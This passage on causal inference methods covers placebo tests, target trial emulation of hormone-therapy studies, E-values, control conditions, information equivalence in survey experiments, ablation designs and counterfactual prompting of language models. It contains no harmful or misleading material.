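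Better overlap made the methods agree, but they could still agree on a wrong answer. They all adjust for the same measured properties, so they share any error caused by an unmeasured one, which makes ten similar estimates from ten methods much weaker evidence than they look.

A placebo test, which looks for an effect where a sound comparison should show none, pointed to a problem that agreement couldn't reveal. LaLonde had already run one on earnings in 1975, before the training began. After adjusting for age, schooling and race, the programme's estimated effect on those earnings was −$4,654 with the CPS baseline, −$7,624 with the PSID baseline and −$21 with the randomised one. Imbens and Xu repeated the test with modern methods, also adjusting for 1974 earnings. Every estimate from the survey baselines was still large and negative, even after trimming.

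The CPS baseline also failed this test, although it gave about the right answer for 1978. This may be because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test can't do, and that adjustment may remove much of the bias. Errors for different kinds of men may also have cancelled out in the average. When Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for men with different characteristics, their estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS baseline, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. A researcher without the experiment would have been right to distrust the CPS result, even though the average happened to be about right.

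### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Observational studies and a randomized trial disagreed about whether taking hormones after the menopause lowers the risk of coronary heart disease, and the conflict affected the treatment of millions of women. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis of the observational studies in which women taking oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of non-users. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative reported the results of a trial that had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the two hormones or a placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which women who are still healthy develop the disease, was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), so the hormones seemed to raise the risk by 29%.

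The obvious possible explanation was an unmeasured side factor. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* suggests that women's ideas about youth and femininity influence the choice of therapy, and that these ideas may be associated with unmeasured factors that affect health. It also mentions a study whose results agreed with the trials once they were adjusted for socioeconomic status.

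But the studies also differed in when researchers began counting cases of heart disease. In the trial, they counted from the day a woman was assigned to start the therapy. In the observational studies, many women had already been taking hormones for years when they enrolled. Suppose that 1,000 women start the therapy and 1,000 similar women do not. In the first two years, 30 users and 20 non-users develop heart disease, and in the next eight years 70 users and 80 non-users do. Each group has 100 cases after ten years, so the therapy has brought some cases forward without changing the total. A researcher who enrols only women still free of heart disease after two years will see 70 cases among 970 users and 80 among 980 non-users. The risk ratio is 0.88, so the therapy appears to protect the heart.

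Target trial emulation avoids this mistake. The researcher writes down the trial that would answer the question, including who could join, what each arm would receive and when follow-up would begin, then imitates each part with existing data. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) did this with the Nurses' Health Study, a large observational study that had suggested a benefit. They treated its records as a sequence of trials. At the start of each trial, they divided the eligible women into those who were starting oestrogen and progestin and those who were not. They then compared the two groups as a trial's investigators would, keeping each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started treatment.

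The apparent protection largely disappeared. The hazard ratio was 1.42 in the first two years (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). Many women had stopped or started hormones after the researchers classified them, so Hernán and colleagues also estimated the hazard ratios if all the women had kept to their original choice. These were 1.61 in the first two years and 0.98 over the whole follow-up.

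Women in the trial also tended to be further past the menopause than the nurses who started therapy. Among the nurses, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for those who started within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 for the rest. Hernán and colleagues concluded that length of follow-up and time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. The evidence on timing is weaker than that on follow-up, because both hazard ratios have confidence intervals that include 1 and the difference between the groups could be chance (P = 0.08). A 2026 review, *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, still calls the idea that timing matters the "timing hypothesis".

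A comparison of the Women's Health Initiative trial with the organisation's study of about 53,000 women outside it also suggests that follow-up matters. *Comparing the Observational and Clinical Trial Arms of the Women's Health Initiative* reports that, after adjustment for diet, exercise and other risk factors, the relative risks of heart disease, stroke and blood clots were still 30% to 38% lower among these women than in the trial. The two sets of results were in "fairly close" agreement once the researchers also accounted for how long ago each woman had started therapy. *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* (Prentice, 2008) likewise finds that both types of study show an early rise in heart disease.

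So most of the conflict probably came from comparing different things. Some confounding may remain, because the intervals in the reanalysis are wide enough to be compatible with a fair amount of it. The conflict can also return when researchers pool studies without first making them comparable. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies from 2000 to 2019. The pooled observational studies still show a relative risk of heart attack of 0.79 among users, but the women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease.

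Later emulations also separate the versions of the treatment. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* uses Swedish registers to imitate 138 trials, one starting each month, with 919,614 women aged 50 to 58. Seven groups of women start different hormone treatments, including tablets and skin patches, and an eighth group starts none.

### Negative controls

Emulating a trial can fix the starting date and the eligibility rules, but it can't adjust for a side factor that nobody recorded. Researchers can still look for signs of one by using a negative control outcome, which the treatment can't affect but the suspected side factor can. LaLonde's use of 1975 earnings is an example. If women on hormones also had fewer fatal road accidents than other women of the same age, the hormones would hardly be the reason. A difference in wealth or caution would be more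 likely, and it might also explain some of the gap in heart disease.

The researcher can also keep the outcome and replace the treatment. LaLonde had two untrained groups, the CPS men and the PSID men. If their 1978 earnings still differed after adjusting for all the measured properties, at least one group would have to be a poor stand-in for the trained men. Experimenters can run a related test on their participants' beliefs.

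A negative control is informative only if it shares the side factor that threatens the main comparison. Road deaths, for example, may reveal a difference in caution but not one in cholesterol. Earlier measurements of the outcome are often the best choice, because whatever affects earnings this year probably affected them last year. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, used to measure how winning changed their earnings from work. Winners of large and small prizes differed in some ways, perhaps because they had bought different numbers of tickets. But the survey covered earnings in each of the six years before the win, and the comparison passed its placebo tests.

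### How strong an unmeasured factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how large a hidden bias would have to be to overturn the result. Rosenbaum's method does this for matched pairs. Suppose a researcher has 20 pairs of similar people, where one person in each pair took a training course and the other didn't, and the trained person earned more in 16 of the pairs. If the course had no effect and each member of a pair was equally likely to take it, the probability of the trained person earning more in at least 16 pairs would be 0.006.

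Rosenbaum supposes that a hidden factor may make one member's odds of taking the course up to Γ times the other's. In the worst case, the higher earner in every pair was also more likely to enrol. The chance that the trained person earned more is then as high as Γ/(1 + Γ), even if the course does nothing. For Γ = 1.5 that chance is 0.6, and the probability that the trained person earned more in 16 or more pairs rises to 0.051. For Γ = 2 the probability of such a result is 0.15. These upper limits on the probability are called Rosenbaum bounds. The result therefore stops being significant at the 5% level when a hidden factor can multiply the odds of enrolling by about 1.5.

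The E-value does a similar job for risk ratios. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced it in 2017, and *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula. The E-value starts from the largest bias that a hidden factor could cause. If the factor is associated with the treatment by a risk ratio of *a* and with the outcome by a risk ratio of *b*, it can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

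*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Setting *a* and *b* equal, and asking when this bias would account for the whole observed risk ratio RR, gives *a*² / (2*a* − 1) = RR. The solution is the E-value:

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

Suppose people who received a treatment were twice as likely to recover. The E-value for this risk ratio of 2 is 2 + √(2 × 1) = 3.41. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both treatment and recovery by risk ratios of 3.41 each, beyond what the researcher had already adjusted for. It couldn't if both associations were weaker, but one can be weaker if the other is strong enough, as with ratios of 2.5 and 6.

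For a risk ratio below 1, the researcher first takes its inverse. The 0.66 from the early hormone studies becomes 1.52, which gives an E-value of 2.40.

Critics object that the E-value adds nothing to the risk ratio it comes from. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 both get 3.41, even if one adjusted for fifty side factors and the other for none. The formula also doesn't account for how common the hidden factor is, and a rare one may cause far less bias than the maximum the formula assumes. An E-value also doesn't indicate whether such a factor is likely to exist. A value of 1.5 might be reassuring in a field where everything important has been measured, while a hidden factor might easily reach 3.41 in another field.

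VanderWeele and Maya Mathur answer part of this criticism in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They advise researchers to name the hidden factors they have in mind and to compare the E-value with known associations, such as those between the outcome and the properties the study measured. They also ask researchers to report an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval around the risk ratio of 2 runs from 1.2 to 3.3, this second E-value is only 1.69, so a much weaker factor could make the result compatible with no effect.

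Even with these additions, an E-value covers only unmeasured side factors. A doctor who read that the hormone result had an E-value of 2.40 might reasonably have asked whether wealth or healthy habits could have effects that large. But the doctor could not have told from the E-value that many of the studies had missed the heart disease that women developed soon after starting treatment.

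## Building a control condition in an experiment

Researchers who can run an experiment can create a baseline instead of searching old records for one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, but the researchers still have to decide what the control group will receive in place of the treatment. It should receive everything the treated group receives except the factor under study. Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, apply this rule strictly, requiring the groups to match in everything, including how much improvement participants expect, except the critical ingredient.

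### No treatment, placebo and active control

Suppose psychologists want to know whether ten hours of memory exercises on a computer improve older people's memory. They test everyone's memory at the start and end of the study. The treated group does the exercises, but it also spends ten hours concentrating on a screen, talks to friendly staff and has a reason to expect improvement.

If the control group takes the two tests and does nothing else, the comparison controls for practice at the test and for anything that changes with time, such as health. But it can't separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of everything else the treated group received. Boot and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, give the example of a therapy for anxiety, where treated patients probably expect to feel better and untreated patients don't.

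Drug trials give the control group a placebo, a pill that looks the same but lacks the active chemical. With blinding, this comes very close to removing only the target factor, although a noticeable side effect can reveal to patients that they have the real drug.

Memory exercises have no such placebo. As the psychologist Daniel Simons points out in the University of Illinois's *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, people can't use a brain-training program for ten hours without knowing what kind of training it is. Psychologists therefore often use an active control, which is another activity that takes the same amount of time. Masurovsky (2020), in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, distinguishes four kinds of control, and he counts only the last two in this table as active:

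| Control | What the control group does | What is equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-contact | Takes the two tests | Practice at the test, passage of time | Time on a task, contact with staff, expectations |
| Passive-task | Watches educational DVDs, for example | The above, plus time on a task | Type of activity, probably expectations |
| Similar-form | Plays a different computer game | The above, plus playing a game and contact with staff | Several details of the game, perhaps expectations |
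| Active-ingredient | Plays the same game without the element that is supposed to help | Nearly everything | That element and any expectations it raises |

One research team tested a game that trains people to do two tasks at once, and gave the control group a version with a single task. Similar-form controls are cheaper because researchers can use an existing game. *Effects of Video Game Training on Measures of Selective Attention* used *The Sims* and *SimCity* as control games. Both groups had the same number and length of sessions, the same contact with the trainer and the same incentives.

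Masurovsky reviewed 19 studies of computer training for healthy older adults published between 2016 and 2018. Ten had only a no-contact or passive-task control, nine had a similar-form control, and none had an active-ingredient control.

A no-treatment control suits a practical question, such as whether a retirement home should buy a memory program or do nothing. But testing the manufacturer's claim that the *exercises* improve memory requires a control group that gets the same attention without the exercises.

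### Why an active control can still fail

Boot and colleagues argue that even an active control is inadequate if participants expect less from it than from the treatment. Their main example is research on action video games, in which people who trained on a fast shooting game improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who trained on a slower game.

In two surveys of 200 people each, participants watched a short video of either *Unreal Tournament*, an action game, or one of two common control games, *Tetris* and *The Sims*. They then read about the tests used in game-training studies, watched videos of them, and judged whether training on the game would improve their scores. People expected more improvement from the action game on exactly those tests where the studies had found larger gains.

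The surveys show that expectations differ between the arms (γ₁ ≠ 0 in the notation of the first section), but not that expecting to improve raises scores on these tests (β₂ ≠ 0). Expected and actual gains would also match if the training worked and people could guess which skills the games exercised. So the surveys don't refute the benefits of action games, but they show that the training studies hadn't ruled out a placebo effect.

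There is some evidence that β₂ isn't zero, but it is also confounded. Masurovsky describes a study that recruited people with two advertisements, one for "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement" and one that only invited them to take part in a study. After the same training, those who answered the first advertisement did better on the cognitive tests. But participants chose which advertisement to answer, and those who answered the first also believed more strongly that intelligence can change, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their scores.

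Participants don't always expect more from the treatment than from the control. Stothart and colleagues ran a similar survey about exercise, because trials had found that older people who took up brisk walking improved more on cognitive tests than those who did stretching and toning. The analysis included 99 people who read about a walking programme and 72 who read about a stretching programme. The two groups expected about the same benefit, and the small differences tended to favour stretching, which counts against a placebo explanation for the advantage of walking. However, Stothart and colleagues had excluded people who knew of research linking aerobic exercise to cognition, so the survey is less informative about real trials, which may well include such people.

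Researchers have several ways to deal with unequal expectations:

- Survey a separate group of people before the trial, and choose a control activity from which they expect as much as from the treatment.
- Tell the control group that its activity should produce larger benefits, so that a placebo effect would work against the treatment. This requires deceiving people.
- Ask the participants themselves what they expect. Only four of the 19 studies in Masurovsky's review measured expectations at all.

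Participants' answers about their expectations can depend on when researchers ask. *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"* reports two training experiments, one that gave participants a questionnaire at the end and one that gave it after they had seen their game but before they started training. People who answer at the end may report an improvement they have already noticed, while people who answer before training haven't yet formed the expectations that come from hours of play. Adjusting the results for these answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the treatment itself partly shapes expectations.

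### When a description changes more than one belief

Beliefs can also confound experiments in which participants only read and answer questions. Political scientists have long observed that democracies rarely go to war with each other, and one possible reason is that their citizens don't want to attack other democracies. To test this, researchers describe an imaginary country that is building nuclear weapons and ask Americans whether they would support using force against it. The researchers randomly vary whether the description calls the country a democracy.

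Randomisation makes the two groups of respondents alike, but it doesn't make the two imaginary countries alike. A reader who learns that a country is a democracy may also picture it as rich, European and friendly to the United States. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, wrote down the condition that such an experiment has to meet. For each respondent *i*, let

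- Z*ᵢ* be 1 if the text calls the country a democracy and 0 if it says the country is not one;
- D*ᵢ* be the respondent's belief about whether it is a democracy;
- B*ᵢ* be the respondent's beliefs about background features, such as the country's region;
- Y*ᵢ* be the respondent's support for using force.

The experiment estimates E[Y*ᵢ*(Z*ᵢ* = 1) − Y*ᵢ*(Z*ᵢ* = 0)], the average effect of the *words*. The researchers want the effect of the *belief* D*ᵢ* with the background beliefs held fixed. Information equivalence is the condition that the words leave those background beliefs unchanged:

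B*ᵢ*(Z*ᵢ* = 1) = B*ᵢ*(Z*ᵢ* = 0) for every respondent *i*.

Suppose the words affect support only by changing D*ᵢ*, which requires information equivalence for every background belief that matters to the answer. Suppose also that the word "democracy" makes some readers think the country is more democratic and makes nobody think it is less so. Then the words' effect on support has the same sign as the belief's average effect among the people whose belief changed. If the words lower support by 12 percentage points and change the belief of 60% of respondents, the belief lowers support among those respondents by an average of 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. Without information equivalence, the effect of the words needn't resemble the effect of the belief.

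Dafoe and colleagues expected the condition to fail in a predictable way, because they assumed that people know roughly which features go together in the real world and revise their beliefs accordingly. Someone who thinks that 50% of democracies are rich, but only 20% of other countries are, will put the chance that the imaginary country is rich at 50% if the text calls it a democracy and 20% if it doesn't. The side factors in a survey experiment should therefore be much the same as those in a study of real countries, so researchers can predict them.

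### Three versions of the democracy experiment

In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues tested this on 3,080 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They wrote three versions of the description, adapting an experiment that Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks had published in 2013.

In the basic version, a country will have its first nuclear bomb within six months and has refused all requests to stop. The text adds either that the country is a democracy and will probably remain one, or that it is not a democracy and shows no sign of becoming one.

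The detailed version also gives the country's military strength, its trade with the United States and whether the two are allies. Specifying these details, which Dafoe and colleagues call covariate control, should stop readers from guessing them.

The last version contains an "embedded natural experiment", an accident within the story that decides what kind of government the country has. Five years ago the country was a fragile democracy, and experts believed that the army would seize power if its popular president died. Then an officer shot him. In one text the bullet hits his head, he dies and the army sets up a dictatorship. In the other it hits his shoulder, he survives and the country remains a democracy. The path of a bullet doesn't depend on a country's wealth or region, so readers shouldn't infer anything about those features from the outcome.

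Dafoe and colleagues ran ten placebo tests to check information equivalence. They asked readers what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that readers would be less likely to treat its characteristics as consequences of its present government. The questions covered the country's region, wealth, religion, race, oil reserves and military spending, its alliance, trade and joint military exercises with the United States, and its investment in American businesses.

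The basic version failed all ten tests. Readers thought the democracy was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and white, less likely to have large oil reserves, and closer to the United States in trade and military matters. In the detailed version, the differences in region, wealth, religion, race and oil were still large. Those in trade and alliances, which the text mentioned, and in investment and joint exercises, which are closely related, were smaller. Only the difference in military spending, the smallest to begin with, disappeared. The shooting story did best, greatly reducing most of the differences and making none detectably worse, while changing beliefs about the country's government nearly as much as the other versions did.

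Some respondents also read a sentence asking them not to treat the situation as being about any particular country. This instruction made almost no difference to their background beliefs.

Yet all three versions led to the conclusion that Americans are less willing to use force against a country they believe to be a democracy. A failed placebo test shows that a comparison has a side factor, but not how much that factor changes the estimated effect, and here it evidently didn't change the sign.

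It is harder to say how much the bias changed the size of the estimated effect. The shooting story gave a slightly larger estimate than the basic version, although the basic version might be expected to exaggerate the effect, since Americans are presumably reluctant to attack a rich ally. This doesn't mean the bias ran the other way, because the shooting story also describes a different kind of country, which confounds the comparison between the two estimates.

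### Limits of each remedy

Added details can't cover everything a reader might imagine, and long descriptions tire readers and become implausible, because some combinations of features don't exist. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. Naming a real country fixes many features at once, but in another experiment that named Iran, readers' background beliefs still differed between the arms.

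Adding a detail to the text can worsen the confounding. If the text places the country in the Middle East, the difference in beliefs about religion should grow, because the negative correlation between democracy and a Muslim majority is stronger there than in the world as a whole. Specifying a consequence of democracy would introduce the same bias as matching on a consequence of the treatment in existing data.

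Embedded natural experiments are hard to write. Dafoe and colleagues couldn't think of a plausible accident that would produce a country like Belgium in one text and a country like Egypt in the other. The result from the shooting story applies to fragile democracies that could suffer a coup, and may not hold for stable ones. But readers of all three versions thought the country sounded more like the Middle East or North Africa than Western Europe, so the results from the other two versions may be no more general.

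The accident can also introduce a new side factor. Readers may sympathise with a president who has survived a shooting and so be less willing to attack his country. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which a rebel shoots a dictator, and the country becomes a democracy if he dies. Sympathy for the survivor should now make readers less willing to attack the dictatorship, but the estimated effect of democracy was similar and slightly larger. This is good evidence that sympathy didn't produce the original result.

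Telling readers that the treatment was assigned by lottery may not fully remove the confounding. Dafoe and colleagues, working with Audrey Latura, studied whether subsidised childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion. Readers told simply that the firm subsidised childcare drew conclusions about the firm itself, so their beliefs about it differed from those of the control group. These differences shrank but didn't vanish when every reader was told that the firm gave out free places by lottery and only the outcome varied. Perhaps the winners assumed that the firm offered many places and the losers assumed that it offered few. Stating the odds in the text could have prevented this.

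Some factors can't plausibly be assigned by accident. Dafoe and colleagues also repeated a study of support for welfare applicants with typically white or black names, and found it difficult to imagine an event that assigns someone a race at random. Adding an assessment of the applicant's work reduced the differences in beliefs about job history and criminal record, but didn't remove the differences in beliefs about childhood poverty or the chance that the applicant would have another child.

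### The dispute over race and democracy

One of the ten beliefs later became the subject of a separate dispute. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that the word "democracy" makes Americans assume that a country is mostly white, and that this assumption largely explains their reluctance to attack it. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. They write the total effect of the word as

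αβ + γ

where α is its effect on the belief that the country is mostly white, β is the effect of that belief on support for war, and γ is everything else. Race can explain the result only if neither α nor β is zero and αβ is most of the total.

In the survey by Dafoe and colleagues, about 16% of respondents thought the democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6% for the non-democracy, so α is roughly 10 percentage points. Even if believing a country to be white lowered support for war by 30 points, this path would account for only about 3 points.

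Tomz and Weeks suspect that α may be even smaller, because people may not think about race until they are asked about it. Some respondents described the country in their own words before reaching any question about race, and coders found no mention of skin colour in hundreds of these descriptions. Tomz and Weeks acknowledge that people may avoid mentioning race or be unaware that they are thinking of it. But their objection applies to placebo tests in general, since asking about a belief can create that belief. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking an open question first. They can also vary the order of the questions, as Dafoe and colleagues did, finding no effect that mattered.

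Rathbun and colleagues had also run an experiment that bears directly on β and γ. Some respondents learned only whether the country was a democracy. Others also learned whether its population was mostly white, and the experiment included all four combinations of race and government. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen 2018) had proposed this kind of design, in which researchers tell only some respondents about an intermediate variable. If assumptions about race explain the effect of democracy, the effect should be smaller among respondents who were told the population's race.

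Tomz and Weeks calculate that democracy lowered support for military strikes by 0.31 on the survey's scale when the text didn't mention race and by 0.25 when it did. The second figure differs significantly from zero (p = 0.02), so democracy seems to matter even when readers know the country's race. Race had no significant effect (p = 0.15).

The evidence that race explains *none* of the effect is much weaker. The reduction from 0.31 to 0.25 has a t-statistic of 0.34, which implies a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.41. Information about race might have removed most of the effect or none of it. In a larger second survey, which compared a non-white country with one whose race the text didn't mention, the effect shrank as Rathbun and colleagues had predicted, but the change was just short of statistical significance. The two teams also disagree about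 whether "democracy" is associated with whiteness in ordinary English. *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models* (Kim, 2026) reports a newer text analysis that supports Rathbun and colleagues on this point.

### Crossing the factors

A factorial design tests every combination of its factors, such as race and government. Researchers can use one when they can't keep a side factor equal but can vary it separately. For example, psychologists can't hide from people which video game they are playing, but they can tell half the players of each game that it sharpens attention and the other half that it doesn't. They can then compare the games among people who heard the same message. The same design can separate the effect of a prompt being part of a test from the effect of its format.

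Crossing two descriptions separates the effects of the words but doesn't guarantee information equivalence. For example, readers who are told that a country is mostly white may still think it is richer if they are also told it is a democracy.

A full factorial design for ten components requires 1,024 versions. Many researchers therefore start with the complete product and remove one component at a time, which requires only 11 versions and is called an ablation study in machine learning. Others start with nothing and add one component at a time.

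These shortcuts give misleading answers when components interact. In the refusal example, the whole release gained 30 points. Removing the training from the new release reduces that gain by 10 points and removing the new prompt reduces it by 25, which adds up to 35. Adding each change separately to the old release gives gains of 5 and 20, which add up to only 25.

The errors can be much larger. Suppose an assistant has two filters that block the same harmful requests, and either one alone raises the refusal rate from 60% to 90%. Removing either filter changes nothing, because the other still works. An engineer who trusted this result might delete both and lose all 30 points. Suppose instead that one component detects harmful requests and another refuses whatever the first has detected. Removing either lowers the refusal rate by 30 points, so the two drops add up to 60.

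Adding components one at a time makes the gains sum to the correct total, but each gain then depends on the order. If the company adds the training first, the training contributes 5 points and the prompt 25. If it adds the prompt first, the prompt contributes 20 points and the training 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 7.5 points for the training and 22.5 for the prompt, which also sum to 30, but it splits the interaction equally between them, which nothing in the data requires.

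With many components, a reasonable compromise is to remove them one at a time, and then in pairs that might duplicate or depend on each other. Ten components form only 45 pairs. Researchers willing to assume that complicated interactions are negligible can also use Fisher's technique of deliberate confounding.

### Factors that never occur apart

None of these methods works if two factors always occur together. Let T be 1 for requests handled with the new training and P be 1 for requests handled under the new prompt, and suppose for simplicity that their effects add up:

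y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + error

If every request with the new training also gets the new prompt, then P = T and the equation becomes

y = β₀ + (β₁ + β₂)T + error

The company could estimate only the sum β₁ + β₂ from its data, so it couldn't divide the original 30-point gap between the two effects. Putting both variables into a regression doesn't separate them either.

When the new training and the new prompt almost always occur together, the few exceptions make it possible to estimate their effects separately, but not precisely. If the correlation between the two is *r*, the standard error of each effect is about 1/√(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Suppose half of 1,600 requests get the new training, half get the new prompt, and 95% get both or neither. Then *r* = 0.9, and the standard errors are about 2.3 times as large. The 1,600 requests estimate the separate effects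 about as precisely as 304 requests would in a balanced design.

The company may also be missing only one of the four combinations. If it has lost the old prompt's settings for the new model, it can still measure the prompt's effect without the training and the training's effect under the new prompt. But it can't estimate the interaction between them, so it has to assume the two effects are additive to estimate how the training would have performed under the old prompt.

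### How precise the answers are

The refusal figures have so far had no sampling error. Suppose they come from 400 requests per combination, with a separate random sample for each. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* requests is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. For a difference between two rates, we square their standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives the following results in percentage points:

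| Effect of the training | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the old prompt | 5 | 3.4 | −1.7 to 11.7 |
| Under the new prompt | 10 | 2.5 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| Averaged over both prompts | 7.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 to 11.7 |
| Interaction | 5 | 4.2 | −3.3 to 13.3 |

The result under the old prompt is weak evidence that training alone helps, because its interval includes zero. A company that had tested only the old release with and without the training might have abandoned the training.

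The average over both prompts is good evidence that the training helps when the two prompts are used equally often. It is more precise than the estimate for either prompt alone because it uses all 1,600 requests. The same requests also give the average effect of the prompt, 22.5 points, with the same standard error of 2.1. If the company had divided 1,600 requests among three versions (the old release, the old release with the training, and the old release with the new prompt), the standard error for the training would have been 3.0.

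The 7.5-point average is the most precise figure in the table, but it weights the two prompts equally, which may not be what the company needs. If the company has retired the old prompt, it needs the 10-point effect under the new one. If 90% of its traffic uses the new prompt, the relevant average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 points.

The interval for the interaction includes zero, so the training may work much better under the new prompt, equally well under both, or slightly worse under the new one. The training effect is significant under the new prompt and not under the old, but this doesn't show that the prompt changes the effect, because the test of that claim is the interaction.

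The interaction is harder to measure than the average effect. It is the difference between two effects, while the average is half their sum, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 2,250 requests per combination. For a true average effect of 7.5 points, about 250 per combination would be enough. Running the same requests through all four combinations would usually reduce both numbers, because differences in how harmful the requests are would largely cancel out.

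## Changing one factor in a prompt

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a patient's sex affects a language model's advice. It changes "male" to "female" in a case description and runs the same model on both versions. This comes close to observing both potential outcomes, because every other word is identical, the first run doesn't affect the second, and no patient can drop out. Two texts that differ in a single detail form a minimal pair, and researchers call this method counterfactual prompting.

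Chance still affects the answers, because a model normally picks each word at random from the probabilities it has computed. Even with this randomness switched off, answers can vary a little. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) ran 500 descriptions of emergency patients through Google's Gemini-3-Flash twice with the randomness off, and 0.4% of the urgency ratings changed. Repeating each prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance.

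Some supposed minimal pairs differ in two respects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a cultural psychology study that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese participants and English prompts to simulate Americans, which confounded language with nationality. Even a one-word edit can confound a comparison, because it changes the prompt's wording as well as its meaning, and the model may infer other facts from it.

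### Answers that change after any edit

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an apparent gender effect comes from the wording. It used 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions, each describing a patient, and left out questions where gender was medically relevant. When every gendered word was swapped, a small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

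This figure alone doesn't show that about one diagnosis in seven depends on the patient's gender, because the answers also changed on 14.1% of the questions when Yang and colleagues left the gender alone and reworded one sentence of each description. A gender swap is a compound treatment, since it changes both the patient's gender and the exact words the model receives, and this model was sensitive to almost any change of words.

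The gap of 0.8 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but that doesn't prove gender has no effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from −1.8 to 3.4 points. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and that gap was significant (p = 0.04). The larger model was about half as sensitive to either edit, so these rates may not apply to today's leading models, which are much larger.

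### Matching the size of the edit

A baseline edit should change about as much text as the edit under study. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reword medical descriptions to different degrees, then gave them to a small Llama model. When the model was asked whether patients could manage their problem at home, 6% of its answers changed if the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words), and 14% changed if it altered 60%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that rewrote half the description, even if gender had an effect.

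To avoid this, they counted the tokens that each targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share, within half a percentage point. Their program measured each attempt and prompted the model again if necessary, up to 50 times. If no attempt was close enough, the program usually kept the nearest one that didn't exceed the target. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matched paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" before "intense ache". The method worked for nearly all the gender edits but often failed for edits that rewrote more than a fifth of the text, where most paraphrases changed too little.

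The test then compares the two edits on the same description. Let *d* be the distance between the model's answers to two prompts. For description *i*,

Δ*ᵢ* = *d*(original, gender swap) − *d*(original, paraphrase)

and the question is whether the average of Δ*ᵢ* is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are close calls, in which almost any edit changes the answer, and those cases raise both distances.

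The simplest choice of *d* is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't. This ignores a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, because "yes" is still the more likely answer. Yang and colleagues recommend measures that use the probabilities themselves, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for each possible answer *k* before and after the edit, and *M* is their average, then

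JSD = ½ Σ*ₖ* *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σ*ₖ* *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)]

This measure is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02. In simulations, it detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, but researchers can estimate them by running each prompt many times.

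### Which effects survived

MedPerturb, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, reported that changes to gender and writing style affected models' medical decisions more than human experts' decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated one of its experiments with matched paraphrases. They made four edits to 100 patient descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. Two Llama models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care.

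Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, and none of the five involved gender. The tests provide less evidence than 120 separate tests would, because they apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of model, edit and question. All five significant results concern colourful language and the smaller model, and they come from two combinations. With 100 descriptions and such a strict correction, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

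Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with repetition of the unchanged prompt. In that analysis, 14 of the 24 combinations showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 showed none against the paraphrases. Comparing the two analyses is itself confounded, because they also used different statistics and different kinds of test. Sensitivity to wording therefore may not fully explain those 12 results, and Yang and colleagues don't try to say how much each difference contributed.

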